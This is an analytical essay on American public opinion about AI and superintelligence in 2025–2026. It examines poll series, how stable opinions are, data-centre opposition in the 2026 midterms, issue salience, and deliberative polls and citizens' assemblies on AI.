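Four other organisations have repeated questions about AI in larger surveys. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University asks by phone whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. It published its first results in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and used the same title for its March and September 2026 releases. Pew asks every year whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned or more excited (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asks what AI will do to the United States over ten years, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of both its surveys.

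| Series | Answer tracked | Earlier results | Latest result | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | Standing panel, but only totals published |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Only totals published |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | New sample each time |
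| Jones | Average support, from −3 to +3 | 0.99 (spring 2024) | 0.46 (May 2026) | New people every day |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative effect on the country | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) | Mostly the same people |

Figures in the table are comparable only within the same row. In March 2026, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community. In the Annenberg survey that ended that month, 49% opposed new data centres in their area. The Annenberg figure was probably lower mainly because 30% of respondents chose "neither support nor oppose". This 16-point gap between pollsters is larger than any change over time in the table since 2023.

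### Steady totals and changing people

Stable totals in the Pew and Gallup surveys concealed changes within age groups. Pew's total for concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup's total was also almost the same in both years, although the share of under-30s who saw more harm than good rose from 30% to 47%. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the share among everyone older must have dropped by five or six points.

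Even these figures don't show that any individual changed their mind. About a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 were children in 2023, so some of the change in that age group comes from new people entering it. Only the Annenberg series includes published results on individuals, because 1,241 of the roughly 1,300 people in each survey answered both times.

Annenberg reports the correlation between people's answers in the two surveys, where 1 means the first answer perfectly predicts the second and 0 means it doesn't help predict it. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. It was 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month, a question to which everyone has a true answer, though habits change and people misremember. Opinions about AI's effect on the country were therefore nearly as steady as reports of using it, which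 is hard to reconcile with most people making up their answers.

A sizeable minority might still be answering at random. In the example above, with 30% tossing coins and everyone else fixed, the correlation would be 0.62. The Annenberg figure of 0.64 covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, so it also seems to leave out those who were "not sure" in either survey, who probably had the weakest opinions. Converse's test needs a third survey. If the correlation were as high over a year as over four months, the changes would look like random answering, but if it were lower, they would look more like people gradually changing their minds.

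The published results also allow a rough estimate of how many people moved. Among those interviewed twice, the share expecting a negative effect fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of 3.7. That margin depends on how many people changed their answer, so the formula can be run backwards:

share who moved ≈ (0.037 / 1.96)² × 1,241 / 1.67 ≈ 0.26

Here 1.67 is the design effect, which allows for weighting. Annenberg gives this figure for the whole sample, and it may be somewhat different for changes. On this estimate, about a quarter of the public moved into or out of the "negative" group within four months, in almost equal numbers each way, so the total hardly changed. If people's second answers had been unrelated to their first, 48% would have moved. Many of those who moved probably changed their answer only slightly, such as from "equally positive and negative" to "somewhat negative".

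So the total is much steadier than individual opinions, as Page and Shapiro would expect. If opinions about superintelligence are no firmer than these, two polls within a year can find the same size majority against it even though many of the people in that majority are different.

### Did the public react to events?

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in negative answers between 2025 and 2026. Gallup doesn't report its sample sizes in the release, but its 8-point rise would be within the margin of error only if each survey had fewer than about 270 respondents, or somewhat more if weighting is taken into account. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,562 adults in April 2025 and 1,397 in March 2026, and the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points. The margin of error on that change is about 4.5 points when weighting is included for both surveys, though Quinnipiac's published margins include it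 only for 2026.

Part of Quinnipiac's increase may be due to the preceding questions rather than a change in opinion. In March 2026, interviewers had just asked people how excited and how concerned they were about AI, and whether it was developing faster than they expected, none of which they asked in April 2025. On Zaller's account, such questions would bring worries to mind. But the effect can't have been very general, because trust in information from AI barely changed, even though interviewers asked about it straight after those questions.

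Much of the increase also came from people who previously had no answer. The share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Quinnipiac found a similar pattern when it asked whether the people leading AI development represent "your interests". The share answering no rose from 37% to 47%, the share saying they didn't know enough fell from 54% to 46%, and the share answering yes was 5% in both years. People seem to have been forming views, usually negative ones, though nearly half still said they didn't know enough.

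Jones's series and Gallup's both became more favourable to AI until about 2025 and less favourable afterwards. Quinnipiac happened to take its first reading in the same month as Jones's turning point. These surveys reach people in very different ways, so a fault in one panel can't explain the pattern. Pew's series has the same shape, but its 2-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance. Opinion probably did become less favourable after 2025, though the size of the change depends heavily on the question asked.

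It also seems to have slowed or stopped by spring 2026. Annenberg found no significant change in general views between its two surveys, and Quinnipiac's September result was 2 points below its March result. Expectations about jobs fit the same timetable. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, whereas YouGov (2026) found no significant change on a similar question between September 2025 and February 2026. Both findings could be right if most of the change came in the summer of 2025.

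The event behind the change is harder to identify. Jones's turning point has a standard error of 19 days, so it could lie anywhere from mid-March to late May 2025. His method also shows a sharp turn even where the real change was gradual. A steady build-up of news and experience would fit his data about as well as any single event.

Opinion on data centres is a much clearer case of the public reacting to events. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to building them nearby rose from 49% to 61%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes protests in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. The rise was slightly larger, at 12.5 points, among the people interviewed twice, so it didn't come from a change in who answered. Their views on regulation and on AI's effect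 on the country moved by 3.4 points or less. Random answering would not shift responses to one question so far in one direction, and a general habit of complaining about AI should have shifted responses to the other questions too.

People's explanations also changed. Jones asks respondents to explain why they support or oppose developing AI, and the odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity multiplied by about 6.5 each year. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 72% of those who opposed a local data centre cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Zaller's theory predicts this kind of change when the news gives people new things to think of, and Page and Shapiro would count it as a sensible response to new information.

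Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First reads the trend differently. In ITIF's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored form of development* (2026), he says that opposition to data centres has grown fast because people are increasingly worried about AI in general, not just about water and energy. General worry may well explain why data centres are so unpopular, but it probably did not cause the increase in opposition between spring and summer, because the Annenberg results show that general worry did not grow in that period. Heavy AI users are also far less gloomy than non-users about AI's effect on the country, yet 60% of them oppose a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users.

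Public opinion can evidently shift by 12 points in four months on a concrete question that is in the news, and a ban on superintelligence could become such a question. But general unease about AI changed little over the same months, and that unease is probably closer to what most people draw on when a pollster describes superintelligence to them.

### Party and age

Republicans have replaced Democrats as the party more supportive of AI since 2018. Zhang and Dafoe found that in 2018 Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did, after adjusting for other characteristics. In Jones's data, Republicans have been more supportive since December 2024, the month after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He suggests that people may trust a powerful new technology more when their own party governs. If so, some of the support and opposition in these polls depends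 on which party is in power.

Differences between age groups have shifted too, though less clearly. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) found that older Americans were less supportive of developing AI in 2018, but in Jones's recent data they are more supportive than the young. Recruitment through Prolific may partly explain the reversal, since pensioners who sign up for online studies are probably unusually comfortable with technology. In Pew's 2026 survey, people aged 65 and over were still the most concerned age group, at 59%, with the under-30s close behind.

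In early 2026, party leaders had not yet given voters many positions on AI to follow. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports responses to a question about whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. Respondents answered "about the same" more often on AI regulation (24%) than on any other area, and the gap between the parties was also smallest there.

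YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that by September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The parties were only 9 points apart on the Sanders-Casar bill that month. If Democratic leaders adopt the ban and Republican leaders campaign against it, Zaller's theory predicts that the 9-point gap will widen, even if nobody learns anything new about superintelligence.

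## The 2026 midterm elections and how much the issue matters to voters

A firm opinion may have no effect on a government if people set it aside when they vote. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people compared with others, especially when they choose a candidate. Critics of the superintelligence polls say the issue has almost none. They argue that people who tell a pollster they oppose superintelligence then vote on the price of groceries, so politicians can ignore their answer, and perhaps nobody should call it a refusal. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 provide some evidence on this, because data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, became a campaign issue across the United States.

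### Ways to measure salience

A pollster can ask an open question, such as what the most important problem facing the country is. Nobody has prompted the respondents, so if they mention AI, it was probably on their minds already. But the political scientist Christopher Wlezien pointed out in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that the answers reflect both how much people care about an issue and how badly it is going. A voter who cares deeply about peace won't name it in a peaceful year. For a similar reason, few voters would name superintelligence, since nobody has built it and it isn't causing anyone trouble yet.

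A pollster's list of issues limits the answers voters can give. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) shows that in February the firm asked likely voters whether the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes or climate change would matter most to their vote. AI was not an option, so voters who were most worried about it could not say so.

Other polls ask people to rate each issue separately. Ratings run high for almost everything, because people don't have to choose between issues. In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, eight in ten adults rated human control of AI highly important. Ortutay and Sanders report that about as many said the same of protecting workers, and that most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Of the goals they mention, only competing with China fell below half, and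 only slightly.

Forced choices produce much lower figures. In Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026*, 1,000 adults could name any number of issues they consider when voting. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) reports the first and second choices of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts.

| Issue | Any number of choices (Verasight, September 2025) | First or second choice (Navigator Research, May 2026) |
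|---|---|---|
| Health care | 70% | 10% |
| Immigration | 58% | 12% |
| Abortion | 50% | 2% |
| Climate and the environment | 44% | 3% |
| Artificial intelligence | – | 2% |

The two groups of respondents differ, and Navigator Research listed Medicare separately from health care, but most of the gap must come from the number of choices allowed. AI got 2%, the same as education and housing, and Americans clearly have opinions about their schools. A low score in a forced choice means that people put other problems first, but they can still have a definite view on an issue they rank tenth.

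Votes are the strictest measure, because each person gets only one per office and everyone has to live with the result. But each candidate holds dozens of positions, so a vote rarely shows what the voter thinks about any one of them.

### Opinion just before the election

By autumn 2026, most Americans were uneasy about AI by the usual measures. The AP-NORC poll questioned 2,140 adults from a random-sample panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of adults held this view, including majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%).

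The Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. It also found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Because that question named a drawback, the answer is better evidence than a simple importance rating, though most respondents would not notice any harm from slower AI development this year.

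Quinnipiac also asked what AI companies should do about the pace of development and offered four options. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. This suggests that the CBS News headline about slowing but not stopping omits a large minority who want to stop. However, the stop Quinnipiac offered was conditional, and presumably fewer people would choose a permanent one.

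Many of the people who worried about survival were more worried about humans misusing AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Superintelligence could lead to either, but the campaign to ban it relies heavily on the second.

Bryson Gillette, the firm that had run the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, asked the most direct question. It polled 1,000 registered voters at the end of September and published the results shortly before the election. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that the firm told respondents superintelligent AI would outdo people at almost any task, including persuading others, planning strategy and doing science. Of these voters, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought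 humans would keep little or no control over it.

Chance alone is unlikely to have produced the majority in a sample of this size. The 58% does not show a drop from the 64% who did not already support superhuman AI in 2025, because the 2025 survey let people choose development after proof of safety, and some of the 58% would probably have chosen that too.

Mousicos suggests that fears about AI could influence the midterms. The poll can't establish that, because it measured how many voters opposed superintelligence, not how many would abandon a candidate over the issue.

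### What happened in November

The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for any other issue, including immigration, health care and AI. About four in ten also said they voted for Congress to express opposition to President Trump, according to WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

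A different question made data centres look far more important. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues major factors, whereas the Associated Press made people pick one.

Campaigns acted as if data centres could win votes. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. One winner, David Crowley of Wisconsin, had opposed any moratorium until his Republican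 opponent pressured him to take a harder line.

The AI industry's money did not always help the candidates who received it. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Senator Graham, a South Carolina Republican, took $4.5 million from AI interests, the most of any recipient that cycle. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline". Technology leaders such as Elon Musk gave much larger sums, hundreds of millions of dollars, to Republican campaigns, according to press coverage quoted in *Tech Insider* (2026), a post by the privacy group EPIC. They presumably wanted many things besides friendlier AI policy.

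Newsweek goes further and argues that lawmakers who favoured rapid AI adoption were the most likely to lose. It had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had scores that marked them as AI boosters. (For the Senate it gives two of five, "or 60 percent". Two of five is 40%, and the 60% seems to include Graham, whom it counted because of her donations.)

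To support this claim, Newsweek would need to show that data centre boosters lost more often than other Republicans in equally competitive seats, and it does not. In a good year for Democrats, nearly all the incumbents who lose are Republicans, and Republicans in Congress tend to support data centres. If about 85% of House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of 15 defeated incumbents to be boosters even if nobody had voted on AI.

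CBS News found in the exit polls that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Their opposition was too weak to outweigh their other reasons for voting Republican.

Some voters could express that opposition without voting against their party, because their town or county put the question on the ballot as a separate measure. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, counts 41 of these measures in ten states. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, written for an outlet that campaigns against big technology companies, count 47. They report that 44 passed and that 77% of the 265,967 votes cast were for some restriction.

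Polls had come close to predicting that share. In a spring Gallup survey cited by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own community. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which about three quarters of voters did. On this subject, at least, people seem to have voted much as they had told pollsters they felt. This is limited evidence about voters elsewhere, however. More than 100 million people vote in a midterm, so fewer than one in 300 of them can have voted on these measures, and those who did lived in places where opponents were probably already well organised.

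### Whether these were votes about superintelligence

EPIC quotes coverage headlined "56% Cite AI in Vote". The figure probably comes from an exit-poll question about data centres, since CBS News reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. If so, the headline presented complaints about data centres as a judgement on AI itself.

Opponents of data centres mostly gave local reasons. Edwards lists electricity bills, water consumption and noise. Levy's *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026) describes farmers and ranchers in New Mexico, already struggling with drought, who feared for their water rights because of a planned complex for OpenAI and Oracle. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds concerns about jobs. According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more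 than electricity prices* (2026), people's support depended most on whether they expected a data centre to improve or worsen life in their community.

All of these complaints would remain even if scientists proved that superintelligence was safe, and most would not apply to a superintelligence built in another state. A local moratorium is also a poor way to prevent superintelligence, because the company can build the same data centre in the next county.

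Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* describes an April 2026 experiment in which the firm told some voters that data centres power technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)" and told others only that they store information and process data. When the description mentioned AI, 35% supported building data centres nationally and 55% were opposed, compared with 37% and 51% when it didn't. If fear of AI were driving the opposition, one might expect a larger difference.

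Another explanation is that by April nearly everyone already knew what the data centres were for. In that case, both groups were thinking about AI, and the experiment can't show how much it contributed to their opposition. But heavy users of AI oppose local data centres almost as often as non-users do, even though they are far less pessimistic about AI's effects. This also suggests that the buildings are unpopular for reasons other than AI.

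The two issues do overlap in places. Mansoor reports that voters' reasons included anger at the power of a small technology elite, and people who object to a few companies choosing where to put data centres may well object to the same companies deciding whether to build superintelligence. People also worry about jobs in both cases. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, said his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity.

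So a campaigner can't fairly cite the midterms as a public vote against superintelligence. The elections are equally poor evidence that the public is content to let companies build it, because hardly any voters had a chance to say so.

### Whether a refusal has to decide a vote

The objection from salience makes two claims. The first, which is largely right, is that legislators lose little by ignoring polls on an issue if no seat depends on it. The second is that someone who says no, but would never change their vote over it, hasn't really refused.

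People can refuse something without caring strongly about it. A woman who won't let her neighbour park his removal van on her drive has refused, even if she has many bigger worries and would soon forgive him for parking it there. How much she cares affects how she will react if he parks there anyway, but not whether she consented.

Low salience can still weaken the evidence that people meant what they told pollsters. Answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and someone who has never had to give up anything for an opinion may not have thought about it much. Legislators may also reasonably give more weight to a minority that cares intensely than to a majority that barely cares. These are good reasons to want better evidence than a poll, though a vote for a candidate does not always provide it.

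To see why, suppose that a voter compares two candidates on every issue and supports the one who comes out ahead. The first candidate's lead is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

where each *w* is how much the voter cares about an issue and each *d* is how much better she expects the first candidate to handle it, with a minus sign if she expects him to handle it worse. Take one of the Republicans in the exit polls who opposed a data centre. In an invented example, she gives data centres a weight of 3 and thinks the Republican is 2 points worse on them, which makes −6. She gives taxes a weight of 5 and thinks he is 2 points better, which makes +10. She votes Republican with 4 points to spare, and it would be wrong to say that she has agreed to the data centre.

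If she expects both candidates to do the same about superintelligence, *d* is zero for that issue, and the issue adds nothing to the total even if she cares about it more than anything else. We therefore can't tell from her vote how much she cares about it.

Probably very few voters in the 2026 midterms had local candidates who disagreed about superintelligence. In Newsweek's scorecard, the average positions of Republican and Democratic lawmakers were close on AI safety, regulation, national security and jobs. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and Democrats averaged 1.97. Data centres were also the AI issue that campaigns fought over. Sanders and Casar proposed banning superintelligence, but only two months before the election.

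A critic can answer that parties choose their positions partly to win votes, so if millions of people cared strongly about superintelligence, some ambitious candidate would have had good reason to run on it. This objection has some merit. Crowley's change of mind about a moratorium shows how quickly a candidate can move when he might lose votes over an issue.

But candidates have to guess what voters care about, and they may consider only the top issues. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters, 93% included inflation and the cost of living and only 6% included AI or data centres. The staff were roughly right about the ranking. Campaigns still went on to spend $380 million on advertisements that mentioned data centres, which suggests that lower-ranked issues can also move votes.

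### Distrust of both parties

People may also ignore an issue when they vote because they doubt any politician would deal with it. In the formula, *d* depends on what the voter expects a candidate to do, so a promise she doesn't believe adds nothing to *d*.

In two polls, more than half of the respondents had no preferred party on AI, so the issue gave them little reason to choose one party's candidates over the other's. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Most of the rest trusted both equally. The Washington Times (2026) describes similar results from an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in spring 2026. In that poll, 20% preferred the Republicans, 19% preferred the Democrats, 33% thought both parties were inadequate and 24% saw little difference between them.

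The distrust extends to people's own parties. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each party said neither was. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher frustrated by the president's opposition to AI regulation, doubted that the Democrats would do better. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

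Such answers fit the 2025 survey, in which two thirds of respondents expected companies to build superhuman AI whatever the public thought. They also weaken the common inference that people who don't mention superintelligence when asked about their vote don't care about it. Some may have given up on getting anything done about it through an election.

Distrust can't be the whole explanation, though. Most voters in the Associated Press survey also disapproved of how Congress was doing its job, but they still voted based on the economy, and data centres still became a campaign issue. A promise to block a data centre is easier to believe than a promise to stop superintelligence, because a state or county can block a data centre by itself and voters can see whether it has. Stopping superintelligence would need Congress and probably several foreign governments.

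A survey could help separate indifference to superintelligence from distrust of candidates. Researchers would show people pairs of imaginary candidates who differ on superintelligence, taxes and health care, and ask them to assume that the winner will keep every promise. Lundgren and Tallberg used a similar method to compare AI regulations. If a candidate's position on superintelligence still made almost no difference to people's choices, distrust would be a poor explanation for their silence on the subject. If it made a large difference, the candidates on offer would explain the lack of votes on superintelligence in 2026 better than voters' indifference would.

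## Surveys that inform people before asking them

Neither elections nor ordinary polls give people much reason to study an issue before they answer. One vote among millions almost never decides anything, so few people would read up on AI safety just to vote well. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, calls this "rational ignorance", a term he took from economists. If rational ignorance explains why most people know so little about superintelligence, pollsters can't fix the problem with better wording. But they can inform a sample of people first and ask them afterwards, which is more direct than estimating statistically what informed people would say. Researchers have two main ways to inform people first, and have tried both on AI.

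### The Maryland study of 2024

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a method it calls a policymaking simulation. Each respondent reads a briefing on a proposed law, rates how convincing the best arguments on each side are, and only then says whether they favour the law. For the program's main survey on AI, reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) had experts on both sides of the debate check the text, then revised it in response. They also tested its readability to make sure someone with a high school education could follow it.

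The researchers surveyed 3,610 registered voters from opt-in online panels in February 2024. They weighted the answers by age, gender, education, income, race, region and party. They report a confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.8 points, which doesn't seem to account for the weighting.

The briefing started with the benefits of AI, including new drugs, earlier detection of tumours and several trillion dollars of economic growth. Respondents then read about biased decisions, fake videos and stolen data. They also read that some experts feared highly autonomous AI that humans could not control, and that others thought these concerns were exaggerated. The table's figures come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence*. For each side, the "convincing" columns give the lowest and highest shares of respondents who found an argument very or somewhat convincing.

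| Proposal | Arguments for: convincing | Arguments against: convincing | In favour | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before the release of AI that makes important decisions about people | 81–87% | 49–66% | 81% | 76% | 88% | 71% |
| Companies must disclose how they trained such AI if the government asks | 79–83% | 60–68% | 72% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
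| A federal agency for AI | 80–85% | 51–61% | 74% | 68% | 81% | 68% |
| A treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 77–89% | 54–60% | 81% | 77% | 85% | 78% |
| A treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 85% | 58% | 77% | 71% | 84% | 71% |

The treaty on large-scale AI comes closest to addressing superintelligence. The roughly two thirds of the sample who considered it read that more than half of the AI experts in one survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction, and that other experts called such fears unrealistic and unsupported by evidence. Countries that signed would agree on rules ensuring that human operators could always shut down large-scale AI, and an international agency would inspect their projects. The researchers based the treaty on proposals from OpenAI, the UN Secretary-General and Gary Marcus, who later opposed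 the Sanders-Casar bill.

Companies could still build large-scale AI under this treaty if they followed the rules, so respondents gave something like conditional support. Because the survey had no question about a pause or a ban, its results do not show how many of them would have preferred a ban.

The argument against the treaty, that inspections of private companies would violate national sovereignty, convinced 58% of respondents. Only 23% opposed the treaty, so at least a third must have found the argument convincing and favoured the treaty anyway. People who had weighed two considerations and decided that one mattered more might well answer this way. The pattern could also come from acquiescence, where people call every argument convincing. But most respondents didn't do that, since only about 40% were convinced by the argument that existing laws made labels on fake videos unnecessary.

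### Whether opposing arguments reduced support

Kull and colleagues asked respondents for their verdict only once, after presenting the arguments. The study therefore can't show how many would have said yes beforehand, or whether the opposing arguments changed anyone's mind. Two later surveys by the same program provide some indirect evidence.

In summer 2025 the Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults nearly the same briefing as in its earlier survey, and a larger share found the arguments against regulation convincing. According to the questionnaire for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 60% were convinced that so much caution would hurt innovation, up from 51%, and 59% were convinced that the market would solve the problem, up from 49%. The arguments for testing were about as convincing as before or slightly less so. Yet support for testing hardly changed, going from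 81% to 79%.

If opposing arguments regularly led people to stop supporting regulation, support should have fallen by more than 2 points as more people found those arguments convincing. But the comparison is imperfect because the 2024 sample contained only registered voters and came from a different panel, and the 2025 respondents may have been more willing to call any opposing argument convincing.

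The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the White House had recently published a plan that opposed regulating AI. Even so, 84% of Republicans favoured government tests, up from 76% the year before. Perhaps people rely less on their party's position when they have arguments to consider, or perhaps few Republicans had heard of the plan.

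The Program for Public Consultation put similar proposals to 2,509 adults in February 2026, this time apparently with short descriptions instead of the briefing and arguments. The program's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports 77% support for the treaty on large-scale AI, the same as in 2024. Support for testing was 78%. Support for a federal agency was 80%, 6 points higher than among the people who had read the arguments.

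So the arguments may have lowered support for the federal agency by a few points, and they seem to have had little effect on support for the other two proposals. But there were two years of AI news between the surveys, and the program chose its 2026 questions because they had already won support in both parties. A proper test would randomly assign half the respondents to answer before reading anything, and it would not cost much more than the surveys the program already runs.

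### How a deliberative poll works

Respondents in a policymaking simulation work alone, so they can't ask an expert what a sentence means or hear from someone whose job is at risk. Fishkin designed the deliberative poll in 1988 to add these conversations. Researchers recruit a representative group and survey it, then send the members briefing materials. Over a weekend or several online sessions, the members discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. At the end, they answer the original questions again, privately.

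A control group answers both surveys without taking part in between. The effect of deliberating is then

(T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where *T* is support among participants, *C* is support in the control group, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Suppose that support for a law falls from 60% to 45% among participants. If bad publicity in the same weeks also lowers it from 60% to 55% in the control group, deliberation accounts for only 10 of the 15 points.

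Johnson's *Can Deliberation Revitalize Democracy?* describes events in which hundreds of people talked for 12 hours in total about subjects such as climate change. Their opinions changed significantly, and members of different parties moved closer together.

A citizens' assembly recruits people in a similar way but has them write joint recommendations. Members meet for several days and usually approve the recommendations by vote. Most of them can accept the resulting document, but it may not show what each of them thinks.

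### What people have deliberated about

Since 2024, researchers, companies and universities have held several such events on AI. Nearly all of those described here dealt with the uses of present systems, and none asked people about superintelligence, a pause or a ban.

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. If researchers compared only the final answers, the margin of error on the difference between participants and controls would be about 9 points nationally and 18 points in Colorado. Measuring how much each person changed narrows the margin somewhat, but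 researchers could still detect only large effects in the Colorado group.

A month later the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the project. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get the user's approval before completing an action.

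An earlier forum, run with Meta, was about chatbots. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), people who didn't use chatbots were at first much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. After deliberating, both groups had generally moved towards each other.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025 and chose their own priorities. This gave them more freedom to raise superintelligence than any other participants in this section. In a survey of 734 residents beforehand, 37% felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31% felt negative, while 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly then wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a tax on providers whose AI causes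 lasting job losses. It did not propose a pause or a ban, but its general message called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously. On average, members viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start.

The University of Edinburgh held a one-day assembly in spring 2026, but its 99 participants were stakeholders, so it provides little evidence of public opinion. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* lists recommendations on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight.

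Learning about AI seems to have made people more favourable towards it in several of these cases. In an experiment with a control group, Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues also found that participants who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of those uses overall, according to a summary on the Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page.

This differs from the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, where people who knew more about AI were more opposed to superhuman AI, and from the Harvard audience that became more worried after a talk on existential risk. The participants had learned about different things. People who learn how a hospital uses AI to read scans have good reason to feel better about that use, but they haven't learned whether anyone could control a system much smarter than its makers. So neither AI companies nor campaigners can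 use these events to show whether an informed public would accept superintelligence.

### Who writes the briefing

Whoever writes the briefing decides which facts and arguments people have in mind when they answer. Expert review helps remove false statements, but reviewers can more easily miss omissions.

Balancing the number of arguments doesn't guarantee a balanced case, as the Maryland question about the treaty on large-scale AI shows. The case for the treaty included the possibility that AI would "go rogue" and try to kill people. The case against it was about sovereignty and didn't mention that a country outside the treaty might race ahead, which is probably the most common objection in American politics. The omission may not have mattered much, because respondents did read a version of that objection when they considered the treaty on autonomous weapons, and 81% still favoured that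 treaty.

The Swiss assembly raises a more awkward problem because its organiser could benefit from its proposals. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it, and one of the center's professors gave the introductory lecture. The members went on to propose lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They may well have reached that view on their own, since universities were the most trusted institutions in the survey beforehand. They also rated EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but people who have just learned about a subject can't easily tell what their teacher left out.

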